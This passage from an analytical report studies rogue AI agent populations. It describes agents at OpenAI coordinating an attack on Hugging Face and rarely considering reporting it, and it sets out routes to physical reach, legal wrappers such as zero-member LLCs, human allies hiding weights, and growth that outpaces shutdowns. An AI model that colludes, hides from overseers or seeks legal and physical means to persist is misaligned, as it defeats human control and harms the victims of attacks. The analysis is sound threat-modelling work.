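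A search of about 1,300 agents' records found none that tried to report the group to a human, and at most six that considered it. A conspiracy of 700 people would probably have produced an informer. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) also reports models protecting other models. But some of the agents that considered reporting the attack saw no way to do it, and might have tried if they had known of one. One agent did refuse to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

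The agents' unity was also narrower than their large number makes it seem. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. Agents with solvable tasks had little reason to look for help, so the group consisted mostly of agents stuck on the same kind of problem and looking for the same kind of trick. They mainly shared information, which an agent can give away and still have. OpenAI supplied their computing power, but a rogue population would have to divide up its own, and a GPU that runs one agent is not available to another.

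Most of the sacrifices were also small, since the volunteers usually expected to fail anyway. The agent that invented one of the riskier experiments withdrew its own version minutes before it was due to run, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

The evidence has weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records. Wijk and his colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they warn that it may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. The size of the group is more certain, because they could trace most messages to the agents that sent them.

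### Trust and drift

The board had no logins, so any agent could post under another's name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

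A signature can't show that the sender still has the same goals. If investigators seized a running agent, they might get its key along with its memory. If the agents run on an open-weight model, investigators could also download it and have it write messages in exactly the right style, so the similarity that helps copies understand one another would also help an infiltrator.

The agents also had trouble following their own rules. They used words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with one another's work, which sometimes worked. For example, when the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead, and another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold.

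Conventions spread partly by luck. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later a different agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and it caught on. Tanaka (2026) calls such chance changes "memetic drift" in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, a paper on groups of language models. If a rogue population split into cells that lost contact with each other, drift could leave them with different habits even if no habit was better than another.

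Shared weights would make it easier for cells that lose contact to find one another again. Suppose 100 cells are cut off, and each has to guess which of two websites the others will use to reconnect. If each cell chooses at random, any two pick the same site half the time. If the model they all run picks one site 90% of the time, any two match 82% of the time. Defenders could also identify the favoured site by running the same model.

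It is much less clear whether goals would drift in the same way, since five days is a short time and all the agents had the same test to pass. The selection for self-preservation that Segerie expects would work over months or years. It might make the agents more alike in wanting to survive while they came to differ about everything else. The incident does show that a group's work can outlast its members, because a later set of agents found the board again after 13 July and took up the signing scheme.

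### What larger numbers add

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better large teams of agents do at a legitimate task. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to recreate large programs from scratch, without internet access, and were scored on how many tests those programs passed. They had no central manager. Every agent had the same instructions, chose its own work and posted its findings where the others could read them.

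The table shows the collaboration gain calculated from these results, using the share of failed tests as a team's chance of failure. The last column shows the result of applying each gain to Crawley and Tanaka's worked example.

| Programs and team sizes | Tests passed | Implied collaboration gain | Critical size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five programs, from 1 to 8 agents | 19.3% to 20.7% | 0.008 | about 26 million |
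| Five programs, from 8 to 32 agents | 20.7% to 26.5% | 0.055 | about 135 |
| Five programs, from 1 to 128 agents | 19.3% to 28.8% | 0.026 | about 1,560 |
| Pandoc (a document converter), from 1 to 1,024 agents | 33.9% to 55.1% | 0.056 | about 133 |

A developer that stopped testing at eight agents would have concluded that teamwork hardly mattered, which supports Crawley and Tanaka's complaint that published results on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. The gains over the whole range, 0.026 and 0.056, fall within the 0.025 to 0.069 fitted to those published results. This mildly supports their formula, but the critical sizes are only illustrations. Passing more tests is different from succeeding more often at a break-in, and Crawley and Tanaka say that these results don't directly measure how well agents would add other agents.

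Large teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while eight agents took an hour and a half and a single agent still hadn't reached 30% after two hours. Speed might matter more than the final score for agents that expect defenders to find them soon.

But going from 128 agents to 1,024 on pandoc raised the pass rate by only four percentage points. At $19,000 a year for each agent on Kimi K2.6, the extra 896 agents would cost a rogue population $17 million a year, so it might do better to put most of them to work earning money.

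Larger teams don't always do better. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains levelled off or reversed as teams grew. One reason, according to *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), is that dividing a job of fixed size among more agents creates more conflicts between the pieces. When software caught these conflicts early, raising the maximum team size from two to eight increased the number of coding projects completed from seven to ten out of 16, but slightly more than doubled the cost.

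Zhan and colleagues' agents had a shared workspace, a messaging system and a searchable record of everyone's findings. A rogue population would need similar tools, which defenders could monitor or remove. When OpenAI finally responded in July, it disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had been using to communicate.

Losing a few leaders might matter less to a very large team. In the group of 1,024 agents, several took on the same specialised roles, so when one failed, another could take over its work. The attack on Hugging Face depended more on a few coordinators, and activity dropped sharply once they and many others stopped.

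### When nobody takes responsibility

A team can share a goal and still neglect it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine copies (one manager and eight programmers). One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It couldn't meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them.

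The teams let more patients go untreated than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. With Opus 4.7 the gap was 36 points, and with the less capable Sonnet 4.6 it was about one. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test all of it. When they noticed missed patients, they were also less likely to fix the problem. These differences explained 84% of the single agents' advantage. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it also occurs among human bystanders in an emergency.

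Letting the agents chat as a group or review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety for the whole program, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

The effect could help or hinder a rogue population. Agents that would refuse to do something harmful on their own might go along with it in a group, as many did in July. But jobs that no agent has been assigned, such as checking whether defenders have found the servers, might not get done. The population could put one agent in charge of them, but that agent would then be a more valuable target for defenders.

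It would be hard to predict which effect would be stronger. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. The other four had gaps of 12 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. So how a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is weak evidence of how its teams will behave on another task.

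### Whether disunity makes a population safer

Disunity makes some outcomes less likely. The kind of takeover Karnofsky describes needs enormous numbers of AIs to keep to one plan, and nothing observed so far comes close to that. Agents that distrust one another or compete for hardware would also have a lower collaboration gain, so their population would have to be larger before it could grow. Defenders could increase this distrust by posing as members, or could offer agents an easy way to report the others.

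But a population doesn't have to be united for part of it to be dangerous. If 6% of 10,000 rogue agents worked together, that group of 600 would exceed the critical size of 463 in Crawley and Tanaka's example. A dozen agents helping someone to make a biological weapon wouldn't need the support of the rest. Disunity would also make the population harder to predict, because defenders who had studied one group, or reached some understanding with it, would know little about what the others wanted. Disunity therefore offers real protection against a takeover but little against serious damage. Defenders also could not count on it to last. The agents at OpenAI went from working separately to attacking another company together in less than three days.

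## What an anonymous online buyer can obtain in the physical world

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did everything through computers. A population that wanted to build, move or repair something would need people to do the work, and the simplest way to get them is to pay them. Price is rarely the main obstacle, because physical services range from a $40 errand to a laboratory contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a population that earned $21 million a year from crime could afford both. But many sellers want to know who the customer is, and all of them depend on buildings, staff and supplies that the agents wouldn't control.

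### Remotely operated laboratories

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use over the internet. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes the usual process. The customer creates a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation and payment information, then plans the experiment in the laboratory's software. Robots carry it out with materials that the customer has sent or the laboratory stocks, and the customer downloads the data. Sometimes the laboratory also ships a product back, which may require an export licence if the customer is abroad.

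There are few such laboratories. *Documenting Cloud Labs*, a 2025 survey for RAND by Lee, Persaud and colleagues, covered 15 organisations worldwide. According to the forum post *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, most of these seem to be private companies' internal facilities. The post lists only three main providers that outside scientists can use. Contracts with one of them, Emerald Cloud Lab, reportedly start above $250,000 a year. That would be little more than 1% of the population's $21 million, but a customer also has to work with the provider's staff, who help adapt each experiment to the machines and ask what the customer is trying to achieve. Tessa Alexanian, who has written a guide to cloud laboratories for policymakers, says this is more like establishing a client relationship than opening an account.

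An anonymous customer would find those conversations difficult. But the conversations happen largely because the technology is still awkward to use, and providers have a commercial incentive to make it easier. Brockmann and colleagues warned that the limited screening might not deter a determined customer who concealed their identity and intentions. The forum post proposes that laboratories screen both customers and experiments, and that laws eventually require this screening. If the laboratories become easy to use before such rules exist, they could lose much of their current protection.

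Factors other than screening also limit what a buyer can do with a cloud laboratory. Brockmann and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone could use one to produce weapons on a military scale undetected. Customers also need laboratory experience to design useful experiments and work out why one failed, and robots can't yet perform every technique.

### What AI models have done in laboratories

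AI can now supply some of that experience. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-5 direct experiments for six months at a cloud laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 had to find a cheaper way to make a harmless fluorescent protein without living cells. It designed each batch of experiments, interpreted the results and used them to plan the next. It tested 29,527 different mixtures, about 160 a day, and cut the cost of the protein by 40%, from $698 a gram for the best earlier method to $422.

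People still did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff prepared and loaded the chemicals, tested some of them by hand, bought others that GPT-5 had suggested and improved two of the main ingredients. Forty-six of the paper's 52 authors worked at Ginkgo. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can plan laboratory research, but we can learn little from it about what a model could do without a cooperative laboratory.

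Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a newer system, AutoDNA, so that AI agents could turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment. 江 reported in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (2026) that in one demonstration it stored digital information in DNA and recovered it correctly, in 11,382 equipment operations. But Turner notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) that people built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, and helped when equipment failed. The demonstrations did not involve manipulating cells or animals.

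AutoDNA tests its instructions in a simulation before running them, which might catch an attempt to measure a sample that isn't in the machine yet. The simulation doesn't assess whether anyone should do the experiment. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, says the laboratory would need a separate security plan, including steps that a human has to authorise.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Suppliers of made-to-order DNA have more experience of screening, but until recently American rules left it voluntary. On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*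 (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in the journal *Science*.

The U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees, so it would affect a rogue AI only indirectly. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes that suppliers who have to screen some customers will screen all of them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, similarly argues that suppliers in other countries may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. Neither effect is guaranteed. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close the gap. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

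It is harder to tell how well suppliers screen now. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), by staff at the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. These targets suggest that the industry has not reached those levels. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep bad actors from learning which suppliers might let an order through. That is a good reason not to publish detailed test results, but without them outsiders will find it difficult to judge how well screening works.

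### Contract manufacturing

Ordering simple objects from a factory can be much like ordinary online shopping. Many companies will cut metal, print plastic or assemble circuit boards from files that a customer uploads. The customer pays and gives a delivery address, and the company usually cares mainly about whether its machines can make the design. But governments generally require a licence to make or export weapons and many goods with military uses, and an identifiable person or company has to apply for it.

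To turn a box of parts into a working machine, somebody has to receive it, put the parts together and find out what is wrong when they don't fit. Software can give instructions, but it needs a robot or a person to carry them out.

Advanced chips may be what a rogue population wants most, but they are also the hardest product to order online. Only a few companies can make them. A customer needs a design, which may cost many millions of dollars to develop, and has to work with the manufacturer's engineers for months before production starts. An anonymous buyer would find it much easier to rent existing chips.

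### Drones and robots

Anyone can buy a small drone in a shop, and companies sell flights for filming, surveying and deliveries. In the United States, commercial flights generally require a registered aircraft and a certified pilot. Some drones can land at a charging station and take off again by themselves, but a person has to install the station and repair the drone when it breaks.

Robots that can do many kinds of jobs would be more useful, and AI models are quickly getting better at controlling them. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts and then ten scored attempts in new rooms. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at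 playing a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But in 90 attempts by the models to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones. The robotics company XDOF tests models by having them control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It could tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed before.

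If robots keep improving at their recent pace, they will soon succeed at tasks they fail today. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that robots' relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. At that pace, within a year the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, in minutes and for about $12 each. Three months is a short period on which to base a one-year forecast, and Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

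An agent that can control a robot still needs access to one. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how GPT-6 Astra painted the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm after an OpenAI employee had set up the arm and brushes. A rogue agent would need somebody to do the same for it, or a robot that was already set up and connected to the internet. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any connected robot or device. How well owners secure their devices would then matter at least as much as the rules for selling new robots. But many connected robots can do only one kind of work. An agent controlling a warehouse robot could move boxes but couldn't repair a power line.

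### People hired for single tasks

An AI that can't yet do a physical task could hire a person to do it. RentAHuman, a website launched on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents hire people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. Workers list their skills and hourly rates, and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions live projects including an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics companies.

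The website's figures show that many people are willing to work for an AI, but not how often they do. By July 2026 the company was reporting more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Landes's earlier report, *Rent-a-Human*, says researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the company was claiming over 70,000 members. A $40 job to collect a parcel from a post office attracted 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Both reports describe the website's early period, and it may work better now. The number of completed and paid jobs would be a much better measure than sign-ups.

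JURIST adds that the agents on the website usually work for a company or a developer, so there is normally a human customer behind the job. A rogue agent would have no human customer behind it. It might not need a bank account if it paid in cryptocurrency, but the arrangement would not be fully anonymous. The worker sees the instructions and the place, and can refuse the job or call the police.

Hired strangers also have no special access. They can photograph a building from the street, but they can't go into its control room. A licensed engineer with access would probably want to know who the employer was. Complicated jobs need people who know one another, have the right training and come back the next day. To get such a team, an AI would need lasting supporters or a company, and either is much harder to arrange than an errand.

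### Ordering a service and running an industry

An AI population that could buy all these services would still depend on human industry. People make the chips its agents run on, cool the buildings that house those chips, and operate and repair the power stations that supply the electricity.

Chips also wear out. Suppose a population owns the 160 H100s that run one copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model, and a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 125 of them just to hold its weights. If the agents can't obtain replacements, about 117 will be left after three years, too few to hold the model. The agents could switch to a smaller model, but they would become less capable while everyone else's hardware improved.

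A population of agents that stole several billion dollars could buy a lot of chips, but it could not gain the ability to make more by hiring people one at a time. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has more than 80,000 employees. At $100,000 each, that many workers would cost $8 billion a year, more than the Binance thieves took. The agents would also need a factory and the companies that supply its machines and chemicals, many of which are in other countries.

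Physical reach therefore depends on more than money. A few thousand dollars buys errands, and a few hundred thousand might buy laboratory work if the provider accepts the customer. To become independent of people, a rogue population would need control of mines, power stations and factories, along with enough robots to run them, a combination it could not buy online in 2026.

Agents that want to exist for decades have a good reason not to destroy the society that supplies their electricity. This gives people some leverage over them, but none over agents that don't care whether they survive. Needing electricity also wouldn't stop agents from causing a disaster while the power was on, and some kinds of harm need neither a large population nor an industrial base.

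The evidence on physical services fits best with Ngo's view that authorised AIs are the greater worry. A rogue agent has to persuade a laboratory to accept it, whereas Ginkgo and OpenAI spent six months helping GPT-5 do experiments. The evidence also supports the part of Karnofsky's argument in which people supply the hardware because running AIs is profitable. It counts against the idea that a population becomes impossible to defeat just by reaching a certain size or wealth, since the people who control power stations and chip factories could still cut it off, though doing so might harm them greatly.

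Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that a superintelligence might get people to do the physical work for it. The limit could also weaken without any rogue AI becoming more capable. If companies automate their mines, power stations and factories enough to run without human workers, an AI that seized control of them would gain an industrial base it could never have bought.

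## Companies, legal standing and human allies

An AI could buy a mine or a power station instead of seizing it, but it would need a legal wrapper, meaning a company, trust or similar entity that lets it hold property and make contracts. A rogue population that already has money might gain more from a wrapper than from another theft, because most sellers are used to dealing with companies and would be wary of an anonymous program.

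LoPucki's law-review article *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) uses ransomware to illustrate the limits of a program without legal standing. The program can encrypt people's files and collect the ransom in bitcoin by itself, but it can't then lease an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier who cheats it, because it is legally property. It could pose as a human, but that is fraud, and business partners eventually expect to meet the person. A company avoids this problem because it can send a different employee to every meeting without seeming strange.

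A company could also rent computing power more cheaply on one-year contracts. At March 2026 contract prices, one frontier-class copy would cost $3.3 million a year instead of $5.6 million. If 100 agents share the copy, each agent's share of the cost falls from about $4,700 a month to $2,750. A provider might ask a new company to pay for the whole year in advance, but agents could afford this if they had just stolen money from an exchange.

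Operating through a company could also let the agents turn a shutdown into a legal dispute. In the United States, a company can sue a provider that breaks a contract, and it has some protection against unreasonable searches. This wouldn't help much if the agents were running on stolen weights or hijacked servers, since a judge can freeze a company's assets and police with a warrant can take its machines. It would help more if they ran an open-weight model on rented hardware and did lawful work.

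### Putting software in charge

The law professor Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that American law already lets software control a company with no humans in it. His argument relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose founders can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

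1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and its hardware to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The fourth step is the controversial one. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But the statute lists the rules that founders may not change, and Bayern points out that the 90-day rule isn't among them. He concludes that an operating agreement could override it. Only one state would have to accept this, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that chartered it.

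Scherer disagrees with Bayern in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern's reply, Scherer argues that an LLC stops being an LLC once its last member leaves, because statutes such as New York's define one as an organisation "of one or more persons". Scherer also expects courts to reject a result that legislators never intended. Bayern answers that definitions don't override a statute's working rules, and that New York's rules let an LLC continue for a while without members. LoPucki also found Bayern's reading questionable, so relying on it would be risky for an AI.

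A company run by an AI might not need human members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other and then leave both. LoPucki thinks this would probably work in nearly every state. He also tested Delaware's rules for corporations by forming one with no board of directors and an LLC as its manager, and Delaware granted the charter. Humans could also remain as figureheads. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 randomly chosen members, where any change needs 990 votes and 20 members have been paid to always vote no, which is enough to block every change. A founder could also lie about who the members are, since operating agreements are private, so much depends in practice on whether anyone checks.

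A company run by rogue AI agents would still need some people. American courts generally require a company to appear through a lawyer, and if nobody answers a lawsuit, the other side wins by default. American banks generally have to identify at least one human who controls a company before they open an account for it. The agents could hire a lawyer and pay somebody to pose as the controller, but either might ask questions or go to the police.

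### Whether such companies would spread

LoPucki expects people to create companies like these out of curiosity, to support a cause after their own death, to finance terrorism, or to avoid blame for what the software does. Governments have a financial reason not to stop them. In 2005, more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from company charters and related fees. Because a company can operate in one place under the company law of another, an AI could choose whichever government scrutinized it least.

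An AI could also make copies of its company, since forming a new one can cost as little as $70. LoPucki gives the example of an AI with a company in each of ten countries, where each government is 90% likely to ban AI-controlled companies. On average, one company would survive. The chance that none would is 35% if the governments act independently, and higher if they copy one another's bans.

Bayern saw few dangers in software controlling a company, because software can already do most of the same things with the help of one willing human. LoPucki replied that a human helper has a conscience, can go to prison and can't be copied. Bayern seems right that a company adds little to what an AI with a willing helper can do. But the police would look for that helper, and a company without one would be much harder to deter.

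Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre developed this worry in a recent paper on "machine corporations", which Markovic (2026) summarises in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. They imagine thousands of these companies registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group challenges them in court, moves its assets to sister companies and forms new companies.

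Suppose a scheme would earn one of these companies $10 million, with a 30% chance of a $20 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, so the scheme is worthwhile, though a human director would also have to consider the risk of prison. If the company has already moved all but $1 million to its sister companies, the fine may cost it no more than that.

Courts have experience with shell companies and can sometimes ignore the separation between companies that the same person controls. They might do the same with companies run by copies of one AI if someone could prove the connection.

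### The law in late 2026

No AI has legal personhood, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). At least four American states prohibit it. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines the laws of two of them, Idaho and Utah. But Markovic notes that such bans would do little about an ordinary company run by software.

Other rules make humans responsible for what their AI does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice from its chatbot (*Moffatt v Air Canada*). Under a California law in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm on its own. These rules help victims who can find a human to sue, which may be impossible with a rogue population.

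Two governments are considering AI-run companies:

- **Delaware.** A draft law would let AI agents manage a new kind of company, which could sign contracts, own property and be sued, as Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, explains. The companies would operate as a test under state supervision. Many of the records they gave regulators would be exempt from public disclosure, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. By early December the draft had passed a legislative subcommittee. It has also met opposition in Washington, where the chairman of the House Oversight Committee demanded documents about the plan in October, as TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports.
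- **Argentina.** President Javier Milei submitted a bill in May to create a category of company for businesses that AI operates, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Human shareholders would be optional. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, points out that even the most autonomous version needs a human representative for some acts and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed.

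An AI that ran a company under Delaware's supervision would be authorised, so it wouldn't be rogue. The laws could still help rogue agents by making companies without human managers look normal. A bank would probably investigate the first such company it saw, but might not once it had hundreds of them as customers.

Rules on disclosing who owns a company matter at least as much. In 2018, LoPucki complained that most American states sold charters without asking who the owners were. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Britain is stricter and requires every company to have at least one human director. Since November 2025, it has also required new directors to verify their identity.

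Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have an identifiable human who really controls it and answers for what it does. They admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is more permissive and proposes "A-corps", which AIs would run day to day but humans would ultimately own. Victims could then pursue the owners. The paper also relies on incentives, since an AI that needs its company's money has a reason not to lose it in court. That is plausible for an AI with long-term plans, but the threat of a lawsuit would be weaker if the AI could move the money first.

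### How well AI runs a business

A legal entity is of limited use to AI agents that can't make money with it. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. The model sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

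In the second phase, with newer models, better software and stricter procedures, the shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. But the AI running it was still naive, and was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans onion futures. A version in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom lost more than $1,000 after reporters persuaded it to give things away, partly with forged documents from an imaginary board.

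Models do better in simulations. On Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of running a vending machine for a year, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in early 2026. It also fixed prices with competitors and promised a refund that it never paid. But that profit of about $7,500 would cover less than two months of a frontier-class agent's share of the rent.

The most ambitious real case is Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Quinn describes how an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the employees. This goes beyond one-off errands because the same people come back to work every day. However, Luna has help that a rogue agent would lack, since humans set up the experiment and can step in.

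These experiments suggest that AI can manage a simple business, but they don't yet show that it can support itself that way. The early failures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. Competition may be a more lasting problem than limited capability, as it is for other honest work.

### People who would help

Human allies could sign documents, receive deliveries and restart a server. They would differ in what they knew and why they helped, so some would be more dependable than others.

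Some human helpers might not know they were working for an AI. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a freelance worker that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Researchers were guiding the model, so this is weak evidence of what an AI could manage alone. Human crime provides a better example. In 2025, an Arizona woman was sentenced to more than eight years in prison for keeping laptops in her home so that North Korean programmers appeared to be working from the United States. With her help, they got jobs at more than 300 companies. Someone like her could be very useful to a rogue AI population, but the police could also find and arrest her.

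People who believe an AI is conscious might help it without pay. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post by Adele Lopez, describes chatbot personas, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that users came to see as conscious. Some users published manifestos for AI rights on the personas' behalf or posted prompts meant to recreate them in other people's chats. Lopez relied largely on public posts, which can't show how many people were involved or how sincere they were. The posts also don't show that the models wanted anything, since a chatbot may just continue a story that its user enjoys.

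The same model is a clearer case of users delaying a shutdown. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying customers within days, after many of them protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Most were presumably customers who liked a product. But if one in 10,000 of 800,000 people were willing to hide a copy of an AI they loved, that would be 80 people in different places. If defenders shut down every running agent, any one of the 80 could restart the population, provided they had the weights and a suitable machine.

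Other people might support an AI because they profited from it. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey built, posted strange jokes and prophecies on social media. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. An anonymous person then created a cryptocurrency based on the bot's favourite joke, and the bot promoted it. The currency's market value peaked at about $1 billion, and supporters sent the bot tokens worth millions of dollars on paper. Ayrey controlled the bot's wallet and reviewed its posts, so the case shows that people will give money to an AI persona, but not that an AI can control that money. The currency later lost most of its value, which left investors who had hoped to sell at a profit with no reason to stay loyal.

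A government would be the most valuable ally, but there is no known case of one knowingly sheltering a rogue AI. A government might do so for a share of the income or for help with hacking, as North Korea protects its own hackers. It might also collect registration fees without checking who is paying them. But a government that sheltered the agents could demand control over them, and they would then be working for a state and no longer be rogue.

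The evidence is thin. It shows people helping chatbots that companies hosted or individuals controlled, mostly at little risk to themselves. Nobody has shown that a rogue AI could keep even one human ally while the police were looking for both of them.

### Whether anyone would object

A rogue population might not need allies if nobody wanted to shut it down. One participant in the 2024 debate doubted that people would hunt down every autonomous AI. The participant imagined the AIs operating like small companies, and people dismissing warnings about them because small companies have never caused a catastrophe. The participant also doubted that the public would care who was behind a useful service, and guessed that few people would leave Facebook even if its chief executive turned out to be a robot. Segerie added that rules against harmful agents would also hinder useful ones, so governments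 might hesitate to adopt them.

A developer would still want stolen weights back, and tax authorities would want to know who owed them money. Without a legal wrapper, it is unclear who would own the agents' earnings. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that the law can give abandoned property to a new owner when nobody can trace the old one, and that AIs which copy themselves and earn their own income complicate such rules. An opportunist might claim a profitable rogue agent as abandoned property. These objections are all less urgent than a complaint from a fraud victim.

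Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that legal standing could make AIs safer, because an AI with some basic rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. Their argument is strongest while AIs need what people can sell them, and would be weaker for an AI that could take the same things by force.

Tolerance could greatly affect growth. Suppose again that an agent costs $4,700 a month to run and a new one costs $5,000 to start. If each agent earns $5,000 a month from honest work, it has $300 left, which pays for 0.06 new agents. If shutdowns removed 20% of the population every month, it would shrink by 14% a month. If nobody tried to shut it down, it would grow by 6% a month and double in a year. At that rate, 100 agents would become about 109,000 in ten years.

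Competition would probably reduce their earnings long before then, and a population that large would be hard to overlook. But by the time people began to worry, it might have thousands of customers, employees and landlords who would lose money if the authorities shut it down.

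## Fixed amounts or share of the world's strength

Whether 100,000 rogue agents would be a serious threat in ten years depends partly on what everyone else has by then. If companies and police forces run billions of better agents, 100,000 old ones might matter no more than a large gang does today, so a relative threshold fits. But if 100,000 agents could carry out an attack that nobody can block, having more agents wouldn't help the defenders much, and an absolute threshold fits better. The same population can be above one threshold and below the other.

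### Why a share might be the right measure

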